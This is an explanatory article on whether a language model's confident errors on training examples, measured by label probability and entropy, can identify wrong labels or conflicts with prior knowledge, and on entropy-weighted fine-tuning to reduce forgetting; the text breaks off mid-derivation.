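# Can a Model's Confident Errors Show Which Training Examples Conflict With What It Knows?

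## What does it mean for a model to be confident and wrong about a training example?

In supervised learning, a program called a model learns from examples that come with answers, called labels. The label for a photograph might be "missile", and the label for the sum 3012 + 2473 should be 5485. For a language model, which learns by predicting text, the label is the next word of the training text. Labels come from people, other programs and the open web, and some of them are wrong. Some of what a model has learned from earlier training is also wrong.

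A model confidently disagrees with a training example when it gives most of its probability to one answer and the label is another. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use such mismatches to search datasets for wrong labels. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, want a language model to keep its old abilities while it learns new ones, and they call the troublesome words in the training text "confident conflicts". In both settings, calling the model "wrong" means only that its preferred answer differs from the label, and the mistake may well be in the label.

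### Probability, loss and entropy

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The model's confidence is the highest of these probabilities, here 0.44. The label probability is the probability the model gives to the label, the answer recorded in the training example. Both terms also apply to image classifiers, which assign probabilities to categories instead of tokens.

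Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to raise the label probability. The quantity that training tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label comes down to

loss = −ln(label probability).

The loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". It is zero when the label's probability is 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The general cross-entropy formula sums over the whole vocabulary, but, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, every term except the label's is multiplied by zero. The loss therefore does not depend on how the model distributed the remaining probability.

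Entropy fills part of that gap. It is the average of −ln *p* over all the answers, each weighted by its own probability *p*:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A distribution with a single certain answer has an entropy of zero, the four words above give 1.21 nats, and 20 equally likely answers give ln 20, or about 3.00. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) base their case on the fact that the formula doesn't include the label. Entropy therefore measures how open a position in the text is, whatever word follows, while label probability measures support for that one word. Both take little compute. A vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, but Diao and colleagues found that entropy calculated from the 20 most probable tokens correlates at 0.999 with the exact figure.

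Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from an enormous body of text, using a smaller dataset, often of questions with example answers. What the model learned before fine-tuning is its prior knowledge, whether true or false. "Knowledge" and "belief" are shorthand here for stable patterns in the model's probabilities. Fine-tuning can damage this knowledge, an effect researchers call forgetting. In one of Diao and colleagues' runs, a small model's score on a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to dropped from 85.2 to 74.5 after fine-tuning on mathematics.

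### Three predictions over twenty answers

Take a question with 20 possible answers, exactly one of which is the label, and three predictions that a model might make.

| Case | Label | One rival | The other 18 answers | Loss | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 each | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In case A the model confidently disagrees with the label, in case B it has no preference, and in case C it agrees with the label. The loss is the same in A and B, since the label has probability 0.05 in both, and the entropy is the same in A and C, since swapping the probabilities of the label and its rival doesn't change it. Identifying case A therefore requires both the loss and the entropy.

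Low entropy does guarantee that one answer dominates, and the proof is short. No answer has a probability above the highest one, *p*max, so −ln *p* is at least −ln *p*max for every answer. Entropy is a weighted average of these terms and cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. Hence *H* ≥ −ln *p*max, which rearranges to

*p*max ≥ e^(−*H*).

In case A, the bound gives a top probability of at least 0.82, and the actual value is 0.95. Any entropy below ln 2, about 0.69 nats, guarantees that one answer has more than half the probability. In one analysis, Diao and colleagues count a token as low-entropy at 0.5 or less, which means the top answer has a probability of about 0.61 or higher.

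Low entropy guarantees a high top probability, but the converse is false. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to one token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 99,999 others. The entropy is then about 1.48 nats, so the bound guarantees only that the top probability is at least about 0.23. The example is extreme, but it shows that a search for low entropy can miss some predictions with a clear favourite.

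The bound also gives a quick test. If the loss is larger than the entropy, the label cannot be the model's most probable answer, because its probability is then below e^(−*H*) and so below *p*max. The difference between loss and entropy is 2.80 in case A, zero in case B and −0.15 in case C. Entropy is the average loss the model would have if the labels came from its own distribution, so a large positive difference means that the label was far more surprising than expected under the model's own probabilities.

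### What a confidence of 0.95 is worth

How much a confident error should count depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*: of the predictions a classifier makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. They also explain why ordinary training tends to produce calibration. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from the answers it rated most likely would lower the loss, and long training on text should already have made such an easy improvement.

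Their experiments fit this account for base models, which have learned only to predict text. These models were well calibrated on question answering when they replied in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement learning for instruction following broke the calibration, and so did letting a model reason step by step before answering. This matters for fine-tuning research because Diao and colleagues' main experiments start from instruction-trained models. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in the meaning of whole answers, so their result does not directly apply to single tokens, but it is a reason to treat a probability of 0.95 from an instruction-trained model with some caution.

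Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence in an answer is not the probability that a conflicting label is wrong. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to its preferred answer on each of 100,000 examples and is perfectly calibrated against their labels. We should then expect it to disagree with about 5,000 of those labels. The 95% is its rate of agreement across all 100,000 examples, and it does not carry over to the disagreements, which are exactly the examples where the model's answer failed to match the label. How many of the 5,000 labels are wrong depends on how many errors the dataset contained and on which examples the model itself gets wrong.

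### When the prediction is taken

A model's probabilities change as it trains, so its disagreement with a wrong label can disappear even if nobody corrects the label. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracks this in multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, trained on data with some labels deliberately corrupted. After five passes through the data, the network predicted the original, correct label for 96.3% of the corrupted examples when a fifth of the labels were corrupted, and for 82.8% when four fifths were. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and after 200 passes the network reproduced 96 to 98% of the wrong labels. A search for confident disagreements would have found many at pass five and hardly any at the end, even though the dataset still contained the same errors.

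*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that correctly labelled examples dominate the first updates and move the model towards the true pattern. Once the model fits these examples, they affect the updates less, and the wrong labels make up most of what remains to be learned. This happens even in a simple linear model.

Language models can go through these stages too. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on additions that included false ones, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add and only then memorised the false sums. By the end they answered new additions almost perfectly but also reproduced almost all the errors, so a model that could add correctly would still answer 7143 for 3012 + 2473. In the table's terms, training had turned case A into case C, although the label was still false.

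Networks don't always learn right labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that, on some arithmetic tasks, networks initially fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones. It reports a similar order on images of handwritten digits. Those networks computed each update from the entire dataset, which can give a wrongly labelled example more influence on the update. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches (Diao and colleagues used 64 examples at a time), so the reversal may be uncommon there. Still, the result means we can't assume that any early snapshot of a model will be suitable for identifying wrong labels.

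For a language model about to be fine-tuned, the natural time to measure disagreement with a label is before the first update. Any disagreement then reflects prior knowledge, because the model has not yet been trained on the new labels, although the pretraining text may have contained some of the same examples. Diao and colleagues instead compute their weights during training, so the weights change with the model. But their runs pass through the data ten times, so from the second pass onward the model has already been trained on the label its prediction is compared with.

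Northcutt and colleagues require out-of-sample predictions, which come from a model that has not trained on the example in question. The usual technique is cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, predicts the labels of the fifth, and rotates until every example has a prediction. This prevents the model from reproducing a label it has memorised. If the model starts with no prior knowledge, it learns only from the other four fifths of the dataset, so a mismatch between its prediction and the label shows that the example does not fit the rest of the dataset. Cross-validation does not show whether the example contradicts anything a language model learned in pretraining.

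### Five explanations for the same numbers

Even when the timing is right, at least five quite different situations could produce case A, in which the model assigns 0.95 to a rival and 0.05 to the label.

The label may be an error, as it clearly is in the sum with 7143. Label errors in real datasets are less clear-cut. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training classifiers, are labeled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the label is wrong only because the dataset has a separate category for missiles.

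In other cases, the label is right and the model's belief is false or outdated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 every time. If a training example had the correct label, 1, the model would give that label little probability. A belief can be outdated when, for example, a model's training text ends before an election and the model keeps naming the previous office-holder.

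However, a false statement in an assured tone is not always a confident disagreement. Kalai and colleagues asked the same model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that assigned a probability of 0.95 to one date would have given that date all three times in about 86% of such trials. The birthday answers look much more like case B, a guess among many candidates.

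The example may also be a rare but correct exception. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model that often meets sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to associate professors only with male pronouns. A training text that continues with "she" then gets a low label probability, even though the text is correct. The model's expectation may even be a fair summary of what it has read, but it is wrong for this particular professor.

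Sometimes the model and the label differ only in wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", as Nakkiran and colleagues observe. If the model puts 0.95 on opening with "Paris" and the label opens with "It's", the numbers are the same as in case A. Nakkiran and colleagues remove the disagreement by adding up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing. Entropy can help identify some of these cases, since it tends to be high where many wordings are acceptable, such as the choice between "essentially" and "basically" that Yu and colleagues give as an example. But it doesn't help when a model has a fixed habit of phrasing. Diao and colleagues illustrate a conflict with "ball" where the label has "truncated icosahedron", but this is arguably also a difference in wording, because a football can be both.

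Finally, a developer may intend to teach the model something new. Diao and colleagues mention teaching a model that the sky is green, which a developer might want for a fictional setting. The model's belief about the real sky is then true, but the label is also correct for the task, and the training is meant to overcome the disagreement.

These situations call for incompatible responses. A wrong label should be corrected or removed, a model with a false belief needs the training that a protective method would withhold, and a difference in wording alone can often be ignored. Yet the label probability and the entropy can be identical in all five situations. Diao and colleagues found that the tokens selected by their criterion included names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise, which suggests that the criterion picks out a mixture of situations. Which of the five do confident disagreements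 mostly reflect, and can anything in the model's probabilities distinguish them?

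## Can confidence tell a contradiction from something merely new?

A training example can conflict with a model's prior knowledge regardless of which is right. The distinction that matters for now is between an example that contradicts something the model has learned and one that adds something on which it had no settled answer. If confidence tracked this difference, a contradiction would look like case A, where one rival answer has much more probability than the label, and a new fact would look like case B, where the probability is spread over many answers.

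A contradiction can be hard to separate from information that is merely new. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests how models reason from premises in a prompt, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. No model has read about this Timmy, but a model probably has a weak expectation that rain doesn't change what children eat, so the premise is also a mild contradiction. The degree of contradiction still mattered a good deal. Models without extra training were right 60 to 75% of the time when a premise added information, and close to the 50% baseline when it conflicted with what they had learned.

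### Sorting statements with GPT-2

Researchers have tested this distinction directly on GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. They used CounterFact, a dataset of simple statements such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French", each with an altered version that gives a different answer. They treated the true statements as familiar and the altered ones as contradictory. For novel facts, they had another model, GPT-3.5, rewrite statements around invented names, which produced sentences such as "Lorien Ilithar was born amidst the Elvish".

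They then trained ordinary classifiers to sort statements into the three groups, at first using activations and gradients from inside GPT-2. Activations are the outputs of the network's units as it processes a statement, and gradients measure how strongly training on the statement would adjust those units. The classifiers were 94.7% accurate with the pretrained GPT-2, and 99.5% accurate after the researchers had fine-tuned it on the facts it was supposed to know. Fine-tuning probably made the task easier because a newly memorised fact produces almost no gradient.

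A further test is closer to the question of confidence, because the classifiers received only GPT-2's output probabilities.

| What the classifier received | Numbers per statement | Pretrained GPT-2 | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the statement's last three tokens and of the whole statement | 4 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| The 100 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities | 800 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
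| A histogram of all the probabilities, with the label's place marked | 400 | 54.0% | 54.3% |
| All of the above | 1,204 | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Activations and gradients | 240 | 94.7% | 99.5% |

Label probability alone separates the groups fairly well. The measures in the second and third rows mainly describe how GPT-2 spread its probability. They do poorly alone, though better than the 33% expected from guessing among three equally large groups. Adding them to the label probabilities raises accuracy to 98.3%. This is consistent with cases A, B and C, where identifying a confident disagreement required both loss and entropy.

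The figures probably overstate how well the method works, though. One input is the probability of the whole sentence, which a name like Lorien Ilithar lowers before the model reaches the answer. The inputs also identify the most probable tokens, so a classifier could learn to recognise the vocabulary of fantasy novels. Either shortcut would pick out the novel statements without measuring whether GPT-2 had a settled answer. The classifiers also learned from statements that the researchers had already sorted, and someone about to fine-tune a model on ordinary data rarely has such a collection. A simple cut-off on loss and entropy is much cruder than a classifier with 1,204 inputs, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work.

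### Discoveries and plausible falsehoods

Results on more realistic text are far less encouraging. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) wanted a language model to learn from documents without supervision, which required identifying which surprising passages were reliable. Choi tested Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 60 passages about science. Twenty stated established facts, twenty reported discoveries made after the model's training data ended, and twenty contained plausible falsehoods, such as a swapped mechanism or an exaggerated number.

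The average loss per token was 1.25 nats for the established facts and about 2.2 for the other passages. Choi expresses such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. It was very large (3.52) between the established facts and the rest, but negligible (0.12) between the discoveries and the falsehoods. The model could therefore use loss to detect unfamiliar claims, but not to identify which of them were false.

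This result partly follows from the test's design, because Choi designed the falsehoods to match the discoveries in loss. A falsehood also need not contradict anything the model has learned, since an invented phenomenon may simply be new to it. The test used loss without entropy, so it could not have distinguished cases A and B. It is therefore weak evidence against a measure that combines loss and entropy, but good evidence against treating high loss as a sign of contradiction.

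Choi then had the model write questions about each surprising passage, answer them and check the answers against its existing knowledge. Discoveries and falsehoods passed every question at nearly the same rate (14 of 20 discoveries and 13 of the 19 falsehoods that Choi could test), although this check ought to expose contradictions much better than a loss figure. The results were also unstable, with one discovery passing one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another.

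### When a conflict looks like doubt

Confidence can fail to reveal a conflict if the model has already learned both sides of it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one version and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. After training on both versions, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Three newer models also split their probability almost evenly, giving each answer between 0.34 and 0.40. When trained on only one version, the same four models gave its answer between 0.60 and 0.66.

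If a training example repeated either version, no other answer would be much more probable than its label. Probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 imply an entropy of at least 1.02 nats, about twice Diao and colleagues' cutoff for a low-entropy token. A label naming a third university would contradict both versions the model had learned, but it would still look more like case B than case A.

Pham and colleagues also tracked entropy through the layers of the network. In the last few layers, it rose towards 1 in the model with conflicting biographies and fell towards 0 in the model without them. Many individual predictions must therefore have been split between versions, so averages like these don't just reflect a mixture of predictions that each firmly favoured one version.

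Pham and colleagues also worded each question in five ways. For 49% of the people with two biographies, which answer GPT-2 XL preferred depended on the wording. In the newer models, this happened for 65 to 69%. The models still contained the answer they didn't prefer. When the researchers amplified the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) that favoured it, the models switched to it in 84 to 99% of cases. With facts about real people and events, they switched in 48 to 78% of cases.

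The even split is partly due to the design, in which each version appeared equally often. On the web, one version of a fact is usually more common, so a model trained on many texts about an old office-holder and a few about the new one may show the lopsided probabilities of case A. But if the two versions were about equally common in training, a conflict will look like ignorance.

### "Ball" and "truncated icosahedron"

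The opposite mistake is to find a conflict where there is none, and the football in Diao and colleagues' illustration is probably an example. The model's prediction, "ball", names the object, while the label, "truncated icosahedron", names its shape, a solid with 12 pentagonal and 20 hexagonal faces. Both terms can describe the same football, whereas the label "cube" would have contradicted the prediction.

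A model's token probabilities can't distinguish a contradiction from something merely new, because they don't measure belief in a statement. An image classifier's categories exclude one another by design, as "missile" and "projectile" do in ImageNet. A language model's tokens exclude one another only as the next piece of text. A football can truthfully be described as a ball or as a truncated icosahedron, but "ball" and "truncated" can't both come next. A probability of 0.95 for "ball" is the model's estimate of how likely the text is to continue that way, and people rarely call a football a truncated icosahedron.

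Longer answers make the problem worse. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "truncated" a probability of 0.001 and "icosahedron" a probability of 0.9 once "truncated" is in place. The whole phrase has a probability of 0.0009, but a criterion applied token by token would flag only "truncated" as a conflict, because "icosahedron" has a high probability, even though the two words make a single claim.

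In Choi's experiment, changing a passage's wording raised the model's loss almost as much as moving from familiar to unfamiliar content. Choi gave the model both the original passages and paraphrases that stated the same facts in completely different words. Before any training, the paraphrases' perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was about 2.2 times that of the originals. This is equivalent to 0.79 nats of extra loss per token, compared with a gap of about 0.95 between established and unfamiliar passages.

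Learning a sentence is also different from learning the fact it states. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The varied material helped models use the fact rather than just recite it. A high probability for one sentence therefore doesn't prove that a model can use the fact it states.

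A confident error can also suggest a conflict where none exists, because a model can guess confidently about something that was not in its training data. One of the novel facts in the GPT-2 researchers' instructions was that Machin De Machine's mother tongue is Kurdi. A model might put most of its probability on French because the name looks French. The label would then conflict only with that guess, since the model had learned nothing about the man.

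A model that knows nothing about a person should predict each answer according to how common it is overall. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tested models on people who were absent from their training data and found that the models began hallucinating about them as soon as they acquired knowledge about the people in the data. Low entropy may therefore reflect a tendency to give definite answers, even when the model has no relevant knowledge.

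### Comparing answers by their meaning

Sampling several complete answers and comparing their meanings solves part of this problem. Suppose a training example places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Portugal. Asked for the country, the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "Spain", 0.25 to "It's in Spain", 0.10 to "Madrid, Spain" and 0.05 to "Portugal". The entropy over these four answers is 1.03 nats, which suggests real doubt. Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning when they measure calibration. If we do the same here, Spain gets 0.95 and Portugal 0.05, and the entropy drops to 0.20 nats. The example therefore belongs in case A, because the model is confident that the university is in Spain.

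Repeated sampling also distinguishes a model that has learned two answers from one that doesn't know the answer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.43 to one university and 0.41 to another, ten independent samples will include both about 99% of the time, and most of the ten will be one or the other. A model that doesn't know will tend to give many different answers. Entropy reduces this pattern to a single number, which doesn't show that there were two main candidates. Asking the question in several wordings, as Pham and colleagues did, also helps because one wording may favour one of the two facts.

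A model can give a wrong answer and still have some knowledge of the right one, which sampling more of its answers can reveal. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes models that learned to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, with their identifier codes. Before fine-tuning, the researchers increased the randomness of the models' answers and noted whether the correct code ever appeared. Of the terms that the models initially got wrong and that were absent from the fine-tuning data, the models got only 5.8% right after training, but the chance was much higher for terms whose correct code had already appeared in a sample.

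Someone or something still has to decide whether two answers conflict. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) gives this task to a language model, which is told to break a required fact into its smallest elements and look for each one in an answer. The model may record a contradiction only if the answer directly conflicts with the fact, and it has a separate verdict for answers that neither support nor contradict the fact. Under these rules, "ball" is too general to contain the fact that an object is a truncated icosahedron, but it doesn't contradict that fact.

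Comparing sampled answers takes more compute than reading off a probability, because each training example needs several generated answers, while loss and entropy come from a single pass through the model. Agreement among samples also doesn't show where an answer comes from, since a model that always guesses "French" for French-looking names will give the same answer ten times.

### Signals from inside the network

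Another approach is to look for conflict in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses probes in systems that retrieve documents before answering, where a document may conflict with what the model learned in training. The paper compares the hidden states for statements that agree with the model's knowledge with those for constructed counterparts that conflict with it.

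The states differed, and the difference was generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the distance between the two distributions (zero if identical) rose from 0.27 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 64. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it was only 0.34 at layer 16. The increase was uneven. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance fell from 0.55 at layer 4 to 0.23 at layer 8 before rising again. Irrelevant text alongside a statement made the states less distinct.

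A probe's one clear advantage over label probability is that a hidden state can reflect a whole statement, not just the next token. But these probes had only two outputs, agreement and conflict. A statement about Lorien Ilithar would have to be classified as one or the other, so the results don't show that a probe can tell a contradiction from something new. The GPT-2 experiments did include novel facts, but internal signals had no general advantage in them. With the pretrained model, activations alone gave at most 90.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the full set of output probabilities.

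Probes might be more useful where two learned facts compete. Pham and colleagues read off a provisional prediction at each layer of GPT-2 XL. With or without conflicting biographies, the model grew steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, entropy began to rise in the model with conflicting biographies. If a model simply didn't know a fact, entropy might stay high throughout. If so, entropy across the layers would distinguish conflict from ignorance, even though they look alike in the output. Pham and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they caution that such readings are less reliable in early layers.

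### What each kind of fact does to the others

Telling contradictions from new facts matters partly because the two can affect training differently. The GPT-2 researchers taught a small model 2,000 facts, then 1,000 new ones, and then 1,000 statements that contradicted the new ones. Accuracy on the original 2,000 fell to about 93% after the new facts and to 18% after the contradictions, even though the contradictions were unrelated to those original facts.

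Using fewer contradictions did not reduce the damage. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was 24% after 100 contradictions and 11% after ten. If each contradiction added to the damage separately, ten should have done far less than 1,000. Perhaps repeatedly training a model on a handful of statements is harmful in itself, regardless of their content.

The researchers also tried confining the changes to neurons the model had used little so far. With new facts, this kept accuracy on the old ones above 98%. With ten contradictions and 8,000 such neurons, accuracy on the old facts stayed at 91%, largely because the model learned only 2% of the contradictions.

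The pattern also held in larger models, up to GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, but these are all old and small by current standards. The statements were simple, and in the main experiment the contradictions denied facts that the researchers had recently taught the model. A model may have learned a fact in pretraining from thousands of differently worded texts, which could make it harder to overwrite. The side effects of overwriting it could be larger or smaller.

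Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that facts the model doesn't know can do considerable harm too. They rebuilt an experiment that Gekhman and others had published in 2024. They asked a model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

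The 8,000 unknown facts probably included both novelties and contradictions, because a model that never gives the right answer may have no answer or may strongly favor a wrong one. Kaplan and colleagues' next experiment avoids this ambiguity by using invented places. After a model learned that a place called Bergadena is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, even though it had nothing to unlearn about Bergadena. The damage grew sharply with the number of invented names. When the names were random codes, such as Loc_fcfb42, even a million new facts did almost no damage.

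Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the network represents them in similar ways. This may also explain part of the GPT-2 result, because a contradiction reuses a subject and a relation that the model has already stored. *How do language models learn facts?* supports the view that novelty alone can be harmful. In its experiments, fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged its recall of the people it had learned about in pretraining, and mixing old facts into the new data helped only partly.

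The harm can also affect unexpected facts. Studies of knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model, usually check facts chosen in advance for their connection to the change. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that such checks don't reveal which other facts have suffered. A method based on confident disagreement can therefore miss the harm done by novel facts. If the model has no confident answer that conflicts with a statement about Bergadena, the method won't flag the statement, but training on it may still make the model get facts about Milan wrong.

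## Does leaving these examples out protect what the model already knows?

If confident disagreements cause forgetting, leaving them out of training should prevent it. Diao and colleagues tried this. They started from the observation that fine-tuning on written answers often damages a language model's existing abilities, while reinforcement learning does much less damage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable.

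They looked for the cause in the training text by comparing the label probability and entropy of each token in the fine-tuning data with those in text the model had written itself. Tokens in the model's own text had either high probability or high entropy. The fine-tuning data also contained a cluster of tokens with both low probability and low entropy, the confident conflicts.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because a model samples text from its own probabilities and so rarely writes a token it gives a very low probability, while other authors aren't limited in this way. The average gap can be small. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a mean token probability of 71% for fine-tuning data and 76% for the model's own samples. If confident conflicts cause the damage, a small minority of tokens is probably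 responsible.

In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues ranked tokens by entropy and by label probability and masked those in the lowest 15% of both rankings. The masked tokens stayed in the text as context, but the model was not trained to predict them. Forgetting almost disappeared on the benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that confident conflicts are its main cause.

The pilot doesn't fully support that conclusion. Masking any set of improbable tokens reduces how much the model has to change, and the pilot compared masking only with ordinary fine-tuning. A run that masked the same number of improbable tokens at high-entropy positions would have shown whether the model's confidence matters or only the low label probability.

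### Weighting tokens by entropy

A mask needs cutoffs and throws training data away, so Diao and colleagues replaced it with a gradual weight. They multiply each token's loss by

weight = *H*₂₀ / ln 20,

where *H*₂₀ is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens. Dividing by ln 20, its highest possible value, keeps the weight between zero and one. Computing the weight doesn't require a second copy of the model.

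In the earlier example with 20 answers, case B gets a weight of 1, while cases A and C both get about 0.07. Entropy ignores the label, so confident disagreement (case A) and confident agreement (case C) get the same weight. This does little harm in case C, where the model has little left to learn. The method slows learning wherever the model is confident rather than detecting conflicts, and the slowing has the most effect where the label is improbable.

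The loss curves from training fit this description. On high-entropy tokens, the loss fell about as fast with weighting as without it. On low-entropy tokens, ordinary fine-tuning drove the loss towards zero, while the weighted version left it roughly stable. The weighted model therefore avoided forgetting partly by not learning the labels that conflicted with its confident predictions.

### Results on mathematics, medicine and tool use

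For the main experiment, Diao and colleagues took 19,000 math problems with solutions written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and kept only the correct solutions. They trained three models on them, then repeated the comparison with medical questions and tasks that require calling software tools. The general average in the table covers MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as word limits) and CLUEWSC (the Chinese pronoun test mentioned earlier).

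| Model and training task | General average: before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy weighting | Target task: before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
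| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

Entropy weighting reduced forgetting in all five comparisons, but by amounts that varied widely. On mathematics, it prevented 3.6 of the 4.6 points of loss for Qwen3-4B, but only 2.1 of 6.0 for GLM4-9B. Squaring or cubing the weight, or replacing it with a steep S-shaped function, also preserved general scores better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit doesn't depend on the exact formula.

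Entropy weighting improved Qwen3-4B's average score over ordinary fine-tuning, but more than nine tenths of the improvement came from one test, CLUEWSC, where the score rose from 74.5 to 83.7. MMLU rose from 76.5 to 76.6 and IFEval from 79.5 to 80.1. CLUEWSC scores are also very sensitive to other changes in training. Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model gave a score of 89.4, higher than the model's 85.2 before any fine-tuning.

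The evidence of broad protection is better for the two larger models. Their CLUEWSC scores hardly changed, and the improvement came from MMLU and IFEval. Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.1 points higher on MMLU and 4.2 points higher on IFEval with entropy weighting than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The Qwen3-4B results are also weak evidence of how much learning is lost by protecting what the model knows, because ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics data raised its score by only 1.1 points. Two of the three mathematics tests have just 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on its test. Qwen2.5-32B provides better evidence. It gained 22.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 21.7 with entropy weighting, a difference of only one point. In tool use, entropy weighting kept only a third of an already small gain.

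All of these scores are probably inflated, because Diao and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and favoured the one with the best mean score across the benchmarks. A developer can't use this method to preserve abilities that no benchmark covers.

In a later experiment, Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of label probability. The mathematics score was 65.6, against 69.3 with entropy weighting and 68.3 before training. They took this as a sign that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. But the model predicts most tokens at low-entropy positions correctly, and the researchers' word clouds for this group show mathematical symbols, formatting commands and function words. The model may have done worse because it no longer practised these. A mask can isolate the conflicts only if it also requires a low label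 probability, like the one in the pilot.

Because every training solution was correct, few of the conflicts can have involved wrong answers or contradicted mathematical facts the smaller models knew. The conflicts more likely came from the larger model's names, notation and phrasing. If so, entropy weighting protected the smaller models' general abilities mainly by letting them keep their own way of writing.

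### Does confidence make the push stronger?

Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts do damage because they produce very large gradients, which can overwrite knowledge stored in the same weights, while uncertainty produces smaller gradients and gentler updates. A short calculation shows that gradient size can't be the full explanation.

A language model first computes a score *z* for every token and then turns the scores into probabilities:

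*p*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ).

If *y* is the label, the loss is therefore

loss = −ln *p*ᵧ = −*z*ᵧ + ln Σ e^(*z*ⱼ).

The derivative of the second term with respect to *z*ₜ is *p*ₜ. The derivative of the first term is −1 for the label and 0 for every other token. The gradient on the scores is thus the list of probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a list with 1 in the label's place and 0 everywhere else. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the label's score in proportion to 1 − *p*ᵧ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

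Write *q* for the label probability. The squared length of the gradient is

(1 − *q*)² + the sum of the other tokens' squared probabilities.

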